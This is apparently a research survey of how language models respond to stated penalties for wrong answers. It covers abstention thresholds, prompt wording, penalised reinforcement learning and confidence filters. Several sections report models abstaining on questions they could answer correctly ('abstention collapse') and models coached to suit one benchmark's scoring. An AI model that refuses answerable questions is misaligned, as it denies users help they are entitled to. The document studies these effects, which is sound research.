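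Telling a model the penalty works for a product with one clear purpose. A general chatbot may get a question about a drug dose and a request for story ideas in the same conversation, so it has to infer how certain it should be before answering each one. A benchmark that always states the penalty doesn't test that ability.

Closed-rubric tests are closer to ordinary use because they show how cautious a model is by default, but the evaluator judges that caution by a standard the model was never given. A model that scores badly may be unable to detect its doubtful answers, or it may detect them and answer anyway, as if the user wanted a best guess. An open rubric helps separate these explanations, though a good open-rubric score doesn't show how the model behaves when nobody mentions scoring.

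### Someone has to choose the threshold

Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to match the penalty for a wrong answer to the harm it would do, because that harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They argue that grading can still be objective if the thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary or even random", as long as the model is told what they are. They compare this to an exam, where students might complain if the penalty were not disclosed.

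Telling models the threshold makes the choice of threshold fairer to them, but that choice can still decide which model ranks first. Suppose Model A has a 70% chance of being right on every question, while Model B is certain to be right on half the questions and has a 10% chance on the rest. Both models' confidence matches these chances, and both answer only when it exceeds the threshold.

| Penalty for an error | Model A | Model B |
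|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 55 |
| 1 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 |

Model A gets more questions right overall, but Model B's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The ranking changes at a penalty of two-thirds of a mark, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 40%. Kalai and colleagues say only that one model "may be best across all thresholds", and here neither is. Whoever chose a single threshold for a leaderboard would be deciding how much each of these strengths should count.

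Random thresholds avoid having to pick one number. If the evaluator draws t evenly between 0 and 1 for each question and rewards an abstention with t, a model that answers only when its probability p of being right exceeds t earns an average of (1 + p²)/2. This is the quadratic scoring rule on a different scale. The evaluator still has to decide how often to draw each threshold, and drawing them evenly gives no extra weight to the high thresholds that matter most in medicine.

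### Hedged answers

The open rubric has three outcomes, so it has no obvious place for a reply such as "I think it was 1912, but I'm not sure". A grader may treat this as an answer or as an abstention. If the date is wrong and the threshold is 75%, the reply earns 0 as an answer and 0.75 as an abstention.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models should be able to answer while honestly expressing doubt, in addition to simply answering or abstaining. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning would not count as one. They say abstaining imposes a "utility tax", because a model that cannot reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones has to withhold many of both.

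Yona and colleagues simulate a model that is well calibrated but gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut the error rate to 5%, it has to discard 52% of its right answers. This share depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of that separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The simulated model scores 0.71, and they report that most published results for realistic factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Even at 0.85, the model would have to discard about 28% of its right answers.

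This argument is stronger against trying to eliminate errors than against the open rubric. Per hundred questions, the simulated model gives up about 39 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones, which improves its score only if each error loses more than about two marks. At a penalty of 1, the model would score higher by abstaining less. The open rubric allows this, because it rewards heavy abstention only when the stated threshold is high.

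The objection to having only three outcomes is harder to answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that the categories are incomplete, calling them a "false trichotomy", but argue that they are still better than grading replies only as right or wrong. They describe the ideal reply as the most useful one in which the model is at least t confident. A model unsure of someone's exact birthday could then say that it falls in autumn. But a benchmark whose reference answer is an exact date may give no credit for this, so it would need new grading instructions as well as a new penalty.

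Yona and colleagues point out that hedging every answer with a warning doesn't help the user decide which ones to doubt. They propose that "I am uncertain" should mean the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. OpenAI's two-answer check looks for the same kind of disagreement, but deletes the answer instead of adding a warning. A warning would be more useful than no answer to a historian who could look up a doubtful date, while someone who ignores warnings would be safer without the answer. Neither method catches a mistake that the model confidently repeats every time.

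## Do language models adjust to the penalty they are told?

A model follows a stated threshold t if it answers when its estimated chance of being right exceeds t and abstains otherwise. Moon, whose November 2026 study is the most detailed test of this, breaks the task into three requirements: abstention must be an available reply, the model must have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and it must compare that estimate with t.

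Abstaining more often after seeing the rule doesn't show that a model meets all three conditions, because the mention of abstention in the prompt may be enough to cause the increase, whatever the threshold.

Moon therefore checks whether a model's decisions are consistent across thresholds. A model that estimates a 70% chance that its answer is correct should answer at t = 0.5 and decline at 0.75 and 0.9. If it declines a question at 0.5 but answers it at 0.9, no single estimate can explain both decisions, because declining implies a chance of at most 50% and answering implies a chance above 90%. Coverage, the share of questions answered, should never rise as t increases.

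This check needs no answer key, but it is only a minimum requirement, since a model that declines every question passes it. A model can also fail because its replies vary by chance or because the stated threshold changes its estimate.

### Small open models barely respond

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. When told never to abstain, the checkpoints answered 35% to 61% of the 1,000 short factual questions correctly.

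On 500 of the questions, Moon compared prompts with and without one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Some prompts also stated a threshold, worded as in the *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues. The table shows the average share of questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

| | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
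| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the rule stricter, but it lowered the checkpoints' abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more. But Moon also tried eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and four of them abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

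The checkpoints had enough information to do better. Moon asked each one whether its own answer was correct, took the probability it gave to "true", and rescaled that probability to match its real accuracy. A program then gave the answer only if the result exceeded t. The program answered 46% of the questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, whereas the checkpoints with the extra line answered 7% to 9% at every threshold. However, the rescaling used the answer key for the same questions. When Moon worked out the rescaling on the TriviaQA question set and applied it to PopQA, the program scored worse at 0.75 than if it had declined every question.

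Without the extra line, the checkpoints failed the consistency check on an average of 13.5% of questions, ranging from 1.4% for one version of OLMo 2 to 40.1% for the final OLMo 3. These figures depend on what counts as abstaining, because many replies never explicitly abstained. When only abstentions in the first sentence of a reply were counted, the final OLMo 3 failed on 54% of questions, while every checkpoint of the other three models failed on 2.3% or fewer.

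### Giving the model its chance of being right

A model could ignore the threshold because it has no good estimate of whether its answer is correct. Moon tested this by supplying the estimate. For 50 questions, the prompt gave a checkpoint its own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare the stated probability with the threshold, t. If the probability was 80%, it should give the answer at t = 0.75 and abstain at t = 0.9.

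Moon measured how much more likely a checkpoint was to give its answer at a threshold of t = 0.5 than at t = 0.9. The score is this difference for stated probabilities of 60% to 85%, where the threshold should change the decision, minus the difference for 20%, 40% and 95%, where it should not. A checkpoint that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The average score was 0.037.

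A model that switches at the right points can also score low, perhaps only 0.22, if it switches gradually. Moon therefore estimated the stated probability at which each checkpoint was equally likely to give or withhold its answer. For the final OLMo 3, this was 55% at a threshold of 50%, 64% at 75% and 68% at 90%, so it rose less than a third as much as the threshold did. For the final Tulu 3, it fell from 11% to 5% as the threshold rose. Tulu 3's decisions also depended about as much on its own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so its failure may not be only a failure to compare numbers.

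The checkpoints' average score rose to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with their own answers in the prompt, though on only 20 questions. But when these two models had to decide whether to answer, with the extra line in the prompt, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. A model can therefore apply a threshold to a number in the prompt without applying it to its own uncertainty.

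### Some larger models respond in part

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that larger models use a stated threshold. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple choice and tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B. They first made each model answer every question and measured the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy. Later they told it to answer only if it was more than T% confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100, and otherwise to choose a fifth option for asking a better-informed model for advice.

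GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold T rose, and its earlier confidence affected its decisions about as much as T did. But it was too cautious, and it responded to T gradually. The next table shows estimates from the researchers' fitted model of what GPT-4o does when it is 80% confident.

| Stated threshold | GPT-4o's estimated chance of abstaining | If it followed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
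| 10% | 24% | 0% |
| 50% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 68% | 0% |
| 90% | 80% | 100% |

Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of all questions at a 10% threshold. With four options, the most likely one always has at least a 25% chance of being correct, so a model following that threshold would never abstain.

The other models weighed confidence against the threshold differently. If a model treats the two as being on the same scale, one extra point of confidence should offset one extra point of threshold. It offset 1.80 points in GPT-4o, 1.49 in Qwen, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma.

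Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's internal activity by adding or subtracting a pattern associated with high confidence. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push toward high confidence. They conclude that confidence causes the decision to answer. But the pattern may also have reflected a preference for answering, because they built it from questions on which Gemma favored answering over abstaining by a large or small margin.

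*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told models the marks for right and wrong answers instead of a threshold. The marks ranged from 1 for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one to 8 and −1. If a refusal scores zero, these marks correspond to confidence thresholds of 89% and 11%. In Moon's summary, frontier models refused more as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximized their scores. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision separately or split it into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. The four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment also adjusted only partly.

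### Others hardly respond

*Honesty over Accuracy* reports that 11 frontier models barely adjusted to the penalty they were told. The researchers stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 marks per wrong answer on three tests: grade-school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. A model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong scores 80 if each error loses one mark, and −910 if each error loses 100. Models trained to reason at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better.

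The lack of response to the smaller penalties is weak evidence by itself. A model that is at least 90% sure of every answer should answer everything at a penalty of 1 or 5, where the confidence thresholds are 50% and 83%. The results for penalties of 25 and 100 are more informative, because the model should then answer only when it is more than 96% or 99% sure.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and asked ten models how confident they were. Neither the models' abstention rates nor their stated confidence changed much. The researchers then calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence. The table shows four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores adjust for the size of the penalty, and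 a model that always abstained would score zero.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

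Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know when they are uncertain but fail to act on it. The low agreement between stated confidence and decisions supports the claim that they fail to act on it. Whether they know when they are uncertain is more doubtful on this test. All ten models still scored below zero after the program took over, so they would have done better by declining every question, and some of the improvement must come from answering less. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 82 percentage points, so comparing that confidence with the threshold correctly would not help much.

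How researchers state the rule may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Kumaran and colleagues gave the threshold directly and told the model to judge its confidence first, whereas *Honesty over Accuracy* stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold, as did Wang and colleagues. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* also stated marks and found that models partly adjusted. Wang and colleagues also tried telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer, which made almost no difference.

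### Wording and rewards can matter more than the penalty

In Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, a right answer earns α marks, a wrong one loses β and an abstention earns γ. Answering then pays when

p > (γ + β)/(α + β)

where p is the chance of being right. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini several versions of these marks on factual questions. Whenever it abstained, they asked for its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

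| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 had almost no effect, although it moved the threshold for answering from 70% to 99.4%. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, but not nearly large enough. With 40 marks for abstaining and only one for a right answer, GPT-5 mini should never have answered, yet it gave 68% of the right answers it had available. The effect of the reward seems to conflict with Moon's result, because t in Moon's rule is the reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstention at all may matter more than the size of the reward.

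Prompts that don't mention marks can have even larger effects. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of questions answered fell from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini and from 96% to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70%. Asking for a confidence figure had the opposite effect. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions under the researchers' full prompt, which combined marks, a confidence figure and general principles such as telling the truth, but 25% when the request for confidence was removed.

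Moon's small models were similarly sensitive to the prompt's wording. At the same 75% threshold, they abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt stated a penalty of three marks, and on 35% and 10% under two paraphrases of the rule. When the prompt gave no threshold and just said they could answer "I don't know", they abstained on 55%.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions, so that abstaining was the only right response. They looked at questions that each model had consistently answered correctly before the change. GPT-5-mini still chose a wrong option 13.1% of the time when the penalty was half a mark, 12.8% when it was one mark and 13.2% when it was two.

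This does not show that the model ignored the penalty. A right answer earned four points, so under the three penalties the model needed a confidence of only 11%, 20% and 33% to make answering worthwhile. It had reason to change its decision only when its confidence was between 11% and 33%. A model should abstain under all three penalties if it realizes every option is wrong, and answer under all three if it is fairly sure it has found the right one.

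The wording of the instructions made more difference. When the prompt gave the marks but didn't mention that every option might be wrong, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 23.5% of the time, and Gemini 3.0 Flash did so 31.2% of the time, up from 9.1%. Part of this difference is sensible, because telling a model that every option might be wrong gives it a reason to doubt them. Kim and Jung also tried a more general instruction about uncertainty, which lowered the rate of wrong choices from 75.7% to 65.0% for GPT-4.1-nano but raised it from 41.1% to 48.2% for GPT-4.1-mini.

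### Newer models and impossible engineering problems

*Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models, including several close to the current frontier, in October 2026. Some problems described a steel beam loaded past the point of collapse or a turbine disk spinning faster than its bursting speed, and the right response to these was "cannot solve".

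With no penalty stated, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 5 of 18 impossible disks and Claude Opus 5 rejected 9. Yang and Wang then told the models that a correct answer would earn one mark, a wrong answer would lose nine and "cannot solve" would score zero, and that they should answer only if they were more than 90% confident. Both models then rejected all 18 impossible disks and none of the solvable ones. Only the result for Opus 4.8 remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

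The same prompt made Claude Haiku 5.5 reject 16 of 20 solvable beams, up from none. The study used only one penalty, and the prompt also reminded the models that they could decline, so it is unclear whether they responded to the nine marks, the 90% target or the reminder. Changing the wording without adding a penalty also helped. Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 impossible beams when told to decline if it could not give a valid answer, and 10 when told to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value.

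Opus 5 had the information it needed in many of the cases it missed. On a new set of 40 impossible designs, it accepted 21 when asked for a full solution, and in 10 of those 21 replies it wrote that the load or speed was over the limit. When the researchers asked only whether each design was feasible, it rejected all 40.

Some newer models did not need a penalty. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs they received under the ordinary prompt, and neither rejected a solvable one. That is better than any result a penalty produced in the small open models, but it doesn't show whether these models would become more or less cautious if the stated threshold changed.

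### How a model's caution compares with a student's

Exam candidates differ by temperament in how readily they leave blanks, and models differ too. Under the rule with a 75% threshold and no extra line, the final OLMo 3 abstained on 70% of Moon's questions and the final Tulu 3 on 4%. The way a test is presented also affects how often candidates and models skip questions. In Baldiga's experiment, describing the SAT to participants lowered the share of questions they skipped by 6.5 percentage points.

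Moon's extra line had a far larger effect, though, raising abstention by 71 points at the 75% threshold. The prompt can even change which of two models abstains more. With no scoring rule, the final OLMo 3 abstained 12% of the time and the final OLMo 2 abstained 1% of the time. After Moon added the line, OLMo 3 abstained 58% of the time and OLMo 2 abstained 81% of the time. An abstention rate from a single prompt may therefore be weak evidence of which model is more cautious in general.

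The explanations for human caution don't transfer easily to language models. Zong and colleagues based their prompt on what people consider before speaking: whether they know enough, what happens if they are wrong, and whether it would be responsible to state the claim as fact. They present this as an analogy and do not claim that models weigh gains and losses as people do. A student who loses marks may fail a course, but the marks in a prompt have no consequences for the model. If models were loss-averse, we would also expect them to respond strongly to penalties, but GPT-5 mini responded more to the reward for abstaining.

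Unlike a student, a model can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, so an evaluator can directly measure how its decisions change with the threshold and the wording. Moon recommends publishing those changes, the abstention rate, and which questions the model chose to answer.

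## What happens when models are trained on penalised scores?

Stating a penalty in the prompt often changes a model's decisions only a little. A benchmark's scoring rule matters most if developers build the penalty into training, because the model may then keep the habits it learned even when the prompt contains nothing about scoring.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same question, a program marks each one, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85. This is the familiar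 penalty of t/(1 − t) with every mark multiplied by 1 − t, which keeps the loss from each error below one mark.

### One penalty, one level of caution

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with two rewards. The model answered factual questions from the CRAG dataset using retrieved documents. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so "I don't know" scored as badly as an error. The other gave 0 for abstaining.

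| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstaining scored as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining scored 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The first reward almost eliminated abstention. It still reduced errors slightly when the model had documents, because the model learned to use them better. Without documents, it raised errors from 44.5% to 57.2%, while the second reward cut them to 16.3%.

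Raising the reward for abstaining also made the model more cautious. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and the trained models abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of the questions. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 gives the best balance, but the score they used to compare the models also gives 0 for abstaining. If the test gave 0.5 instead, the model trained with 0.5 would score highest, with 51.6 against 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

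*Honesty over Accuracy* reports results for a wider range of penalties. Its researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on difficult competition mathematics and tested each on 2,538 problems. The last two columns of the table give marks per hundred problems, calculated from the other columns.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error loses 1 | Score if an error loses 10 |
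|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 77 | −26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 81 | 25 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 80 | 25 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 77 | 30 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

Training with a penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and reduced right answers by less than one percentage point, although about a quarter of the improvement came from fewer formatting mistakes. A penalty of 10 reduced errors by nine percentage points and right answers by 26. That improves the score when each error loses ten marks, but when an error loses only one, this model scores 17 marks less than the model trained with no penalty.

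The researchers suggest using the specialists in sequence, starting with the most cautious model and passing the question to the next whenever a model abstains. The full chain of five got 90.0% right with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem, but it got 10.0% wrong because the last model almost never abstains. Without that model, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong.

### When a model stops answering

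Steep penalties can make a model abstain too often. Another experiment in *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a smaller model on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles about a quarter of the way through training, but this rate later fell to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything.

According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), whether a model keeps answering under a penalty depends on how fast its accuracy improves. One model initially got 70% of a set of problems with numerical answers right, so it would break even at a penalty of 2.34. When the penalty was a quarter higher, the model needed 75% accuracy to break even. It passed that level within 40 training steps and kept answering 94% of the time. When the penalty was four times the original break-even value, it needed 90%. Its accuracy when answering reached only 80% in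 one run and 77% in another, and it gradually stopped answering.

A model can also learn to abstain on questions it could answer correctly. Suppose it has a 95% chance of being right on half the training questions and a 10% chance on the other half. If a right answer earns one mark and an error loses three, answering gains an average of 0.8 marks on an easy question and loses 2.6 on a hard one, for an overall average of −0.9. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But saying "I don't know" more often on every question also raises the average reward, from −0.9 towards 0, and a model may learn that first. Once it almost never answers, all its sampled replies to a question are abstentions with the same score, so training has no score differences to learn from and cannot restore the correct answers.

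Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyze this collapse mathematically. Developers often add a term to training that pulls the model back toward its original behavior. They find that this term can't be relied on to prevent the collapse, because its pull on the decision to answer fades together with the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero, so the model appears to be improving.

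Che and colleagues then produced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model by training it on a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose marks. They tracked 500 questions that the model usually got right. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from essentially 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

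The setup favored collapse, since the researchers chose the mixture for that purpose and made the model decide with its first word whether to answer. Training on questions where answering loses marks does not always cause collapse. In the *TruthRL* experiments, a Qwen model without documents started with a net score of −17 on CRAG but still answered a third of the questions after training. However, *KARL* (2026) reports an irreversible "abstention trap" with the same +1, 0 and −1 reward. Early in training, many groups of replies contained only errors and abstentions, so the model learned to abstain before it had found the right answers.

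### Training one model to follow any threshold

Training a separate model for every penalty is inconvenient, so several teams have tried to train one model that adjusts to a threshold stated in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, drew a random threshold for each training question and set the penalty to match. The model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even at zero, where it should always answer. A similar design in *Honesty over Accuracy* worked slightly better. Raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 increased abstention by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one given the penalty in its prompt, which suggests that the prompted model had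 mostly learned an average level of caution.

To test whether some training choices might help, Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with four recipes, three times each, on 504 factual questions. They used thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% in training, and 65% and 85% in testing. The recipes varied the number of replies in a comparison group, the thresholds paired with each question, and whether the reward depended on the stated threshold. None of these choices made a consistent difference. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points after training with a reward that matched the stated threshold, and by 2.2 points after training with one that ignored it.

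*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of Wu and colleagues' method to a detail of the training algorithm. Suppose a group has four wrong answers and four abstentions. With a penalty of 1, each wrong answer scores 0.5 below the group's average, and with a penalty of 9 it scores 4.5 below. The algorithm then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. The result is −1 both times, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. It matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

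He and colleagues removed the division. They also began training with the full penalty and gradually scaled down the marks at high thresholds, because very large penalties made training unstable. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model increased its abstentions from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This is good evidence that one model can learn to adjust to the stated threshold, though 81% is short of the requested 90%.

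The division cannot explain every earlier failure, because Terven and colleagues had already left it out, as had *Honesty over Accuracy*. In Terven and colleagues' case, the scaling of the reward may have mattered more. When He and colleagues used rewards of 1 − t and −t from the start of training, their model also failed to distinguish the thresholds.

Moon tried a more direct method, fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. The examples, drawn from about 2,300 trivia questions, showed OLMo 3 7B answering when its estimated chance of being right was above the stated threshold and saying "I don't know" otherwise. One version learned from examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, and another from examples with thresholds of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

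| Stated threshold | Answered after training at two thresholds | Answered after training at four |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 64% |
| 50% | 31% | 27% |
| 75% | 1% | 5% |

The model trained at two thresholds answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, although the lower threshold is more permissive. At the 90% threshold, almost all of its training examples had "I don't know" as the response. The model trained at four thresholds abstained steadily more often as the threshold rose. At 40% and 60%, which were not used in its training, it scored better than it would have by always abstaining. But it failed a test that Moon had set in advance, which required its choices at an unseen threshold to match the training rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighboring one. The test measures how precisely the model learned the rule, so a model could fail it and still respond usefully to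 the threshold.

The learned caution was also fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer about 93% of the questions at the 75% threshold. The method worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. After training at two thresholds, its score at the 75% threshold rose from below the always-abstain score to above it.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

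Instead of teaching a model when to abstain, a developer can let it answer every question, estimate the chance that each answer is right, and have a program withhold answers that fall below a threshold. The program always applies the threshold, and raising it never lets more answers through, but how well this works depends on how accurate the estimates are.

Terven and colleagues compared this approach with their reinforcement learning runs. For the simpler of their two filters, they asked the original model whether its answer was true and used 500 marked questions to convert its response into a realistic probability. The other filter was a copy of the model trained on 8,000 marked answers to recognize right ones. The scores are marks per hundred questions, averaged over the 65% and 85% thresholds.

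| | TriviaQA questions answered | Errors among those answers | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | −14.12 | −27.86 |
| Best reinforcement learning recipe | 28% | 22% | 0.91 | −2.25 |
| Simple filter | 20% | 23% | 2.42 | −3.08 |
| Trained filter | 31% | 15% | 4.25 | −1.20 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, the trained filter answered more questions than the simple one and made fewer errors. It took less than two hours to train in total, compared with almost 24 for the reinforcement learning runs. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, every method scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. Correcting the marks for some answers that the automatic marking had wrongly rejected raised the trained filter's score there to about −0.4, too close to zero to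 distinguish from it.

Moon also found that an outside threshold worked better than the fine-tuned decisions. Half of the test questions came from TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and half from another set, PopQA. On OLMo 3, with both sets combined, the outside threshold beat both fine-tuning and always abstaining at 75%, but only with more than 100 marked examples. In the separate tests on 12 small models, estimates adjusted on TriviaQA were too optimistic on PopQA at 75% and did badly there, with the program releasing 29% of the answers. Estimates adjusted on PopQA were cautious on TriviaQA and did well there at 50%.

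Training a model to decide when to abstain can still work better than applying a threshold to its stated confidence when the penalty for errors is high. *Honesty over Accuracy* compares its mathematics specialists with a model trained to state its confidence, whose answers counted only if that confidence met the threshold matching the penalty. The two did about equally well with no penalty. At a penalty of 10, both got just under 3% of the problems wrong, but the specialist got 63% right and the other model 43%. Coarse confidence figures may account for some of this gap. A model that He and colleagues trained by the same method stated confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so a threshold of 91% would accept only answers with 100% confidence. In their own comparison, applying a threshold worked better with a 4-billion-parameter model, and the learned decision worked better with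 a 30-billion-parameter one. On two sets of hard factual questions, both methods scored below always abstaining at both sizes.

Training can also improve the confidence estimates themselves. After their first method failed, Wu and colleagues made the model state its confidence with every answer and scored it with the proper scoring rule obtained by averaging over all thresholds. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The chance that it gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.72 to 0.90 on hard mathematics problems, and from 0.56 to 0.70 on SimpleQA. Part of the skill carried over to factual questions, although the model got only 6% of them right and remained badly overconfident. Che and colleagues recommend the same approach as a remedy for collapse, because a model that must answer every question cannot learn to abstain from all of them during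 training.

### Coaching for one exam

If a popular benchmark deducts one mark per error and developers train for it, their models will learn to answer whenever their confidence is above 50%. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the +1, 0 and −1 reward sets this same threshold regardless of how hard the questions are. Coaching for a particular exam has the same effect on students. A student who has learned to answer after eliminating one of four options does well under formula scoring, but would lose marks on average by doing so in an exam that deducted three marks per error. A model's users likewise need different levels of caution for different questions.

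A model would gain less from a single habit if the benchmark used several penalties and the model could see which one applied. The benchmark should also include thresholds and wordings that developers could not have trained on, since Moon's models lost their caution after one sentence was added. It should include new subjects too, because estimates that worked on one set of trivia questions failed on another.

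Benchmark designers often select questions that current models get wrong. If developers train a model on similar questions with a steep penalty for wrong answers, it can collapse. The risk is greater for weaker models, which lose marks by answering at penalties where the best models gain. All these experiments used models with at most 30 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how readily the largest models would collapse or learn to follow a stated threshold.

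## Does penalising errors change what a benchmark measures?

Under a penalty, a model's score depends on how much it knows, how readily it answers and how well it chooses which questions to answer. A little algebra shows how these combine. Suppose a model gets R questions right and W wrong on a test of N questions. With a threshold of t, each wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) marks, so the average score per question is

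[R − W × t/(1 − t)]/N

Write c for coverage, the share of questions answered, and a for accuracy on those questions. Then R/N equals c × a, and W/N equals c × (1 − a). Substituting these gives

Score = c × (a − t)/(1 − t)

Moon uses a version of this formula for tests that give t marks for an abstention. On that scale, a model's lead over one that always abstains is c × (a − t).

Because the formula multiplies coverage by the margin over the threshold, very different models can get the same score. In this invented example, Model A answers all 100 questions, while Model B answers only the ones it is almost certain about.

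| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 23 |
| Wrong | 20 | 1 |
| Abstained | 0 | 76 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 60 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 20 | 20 |
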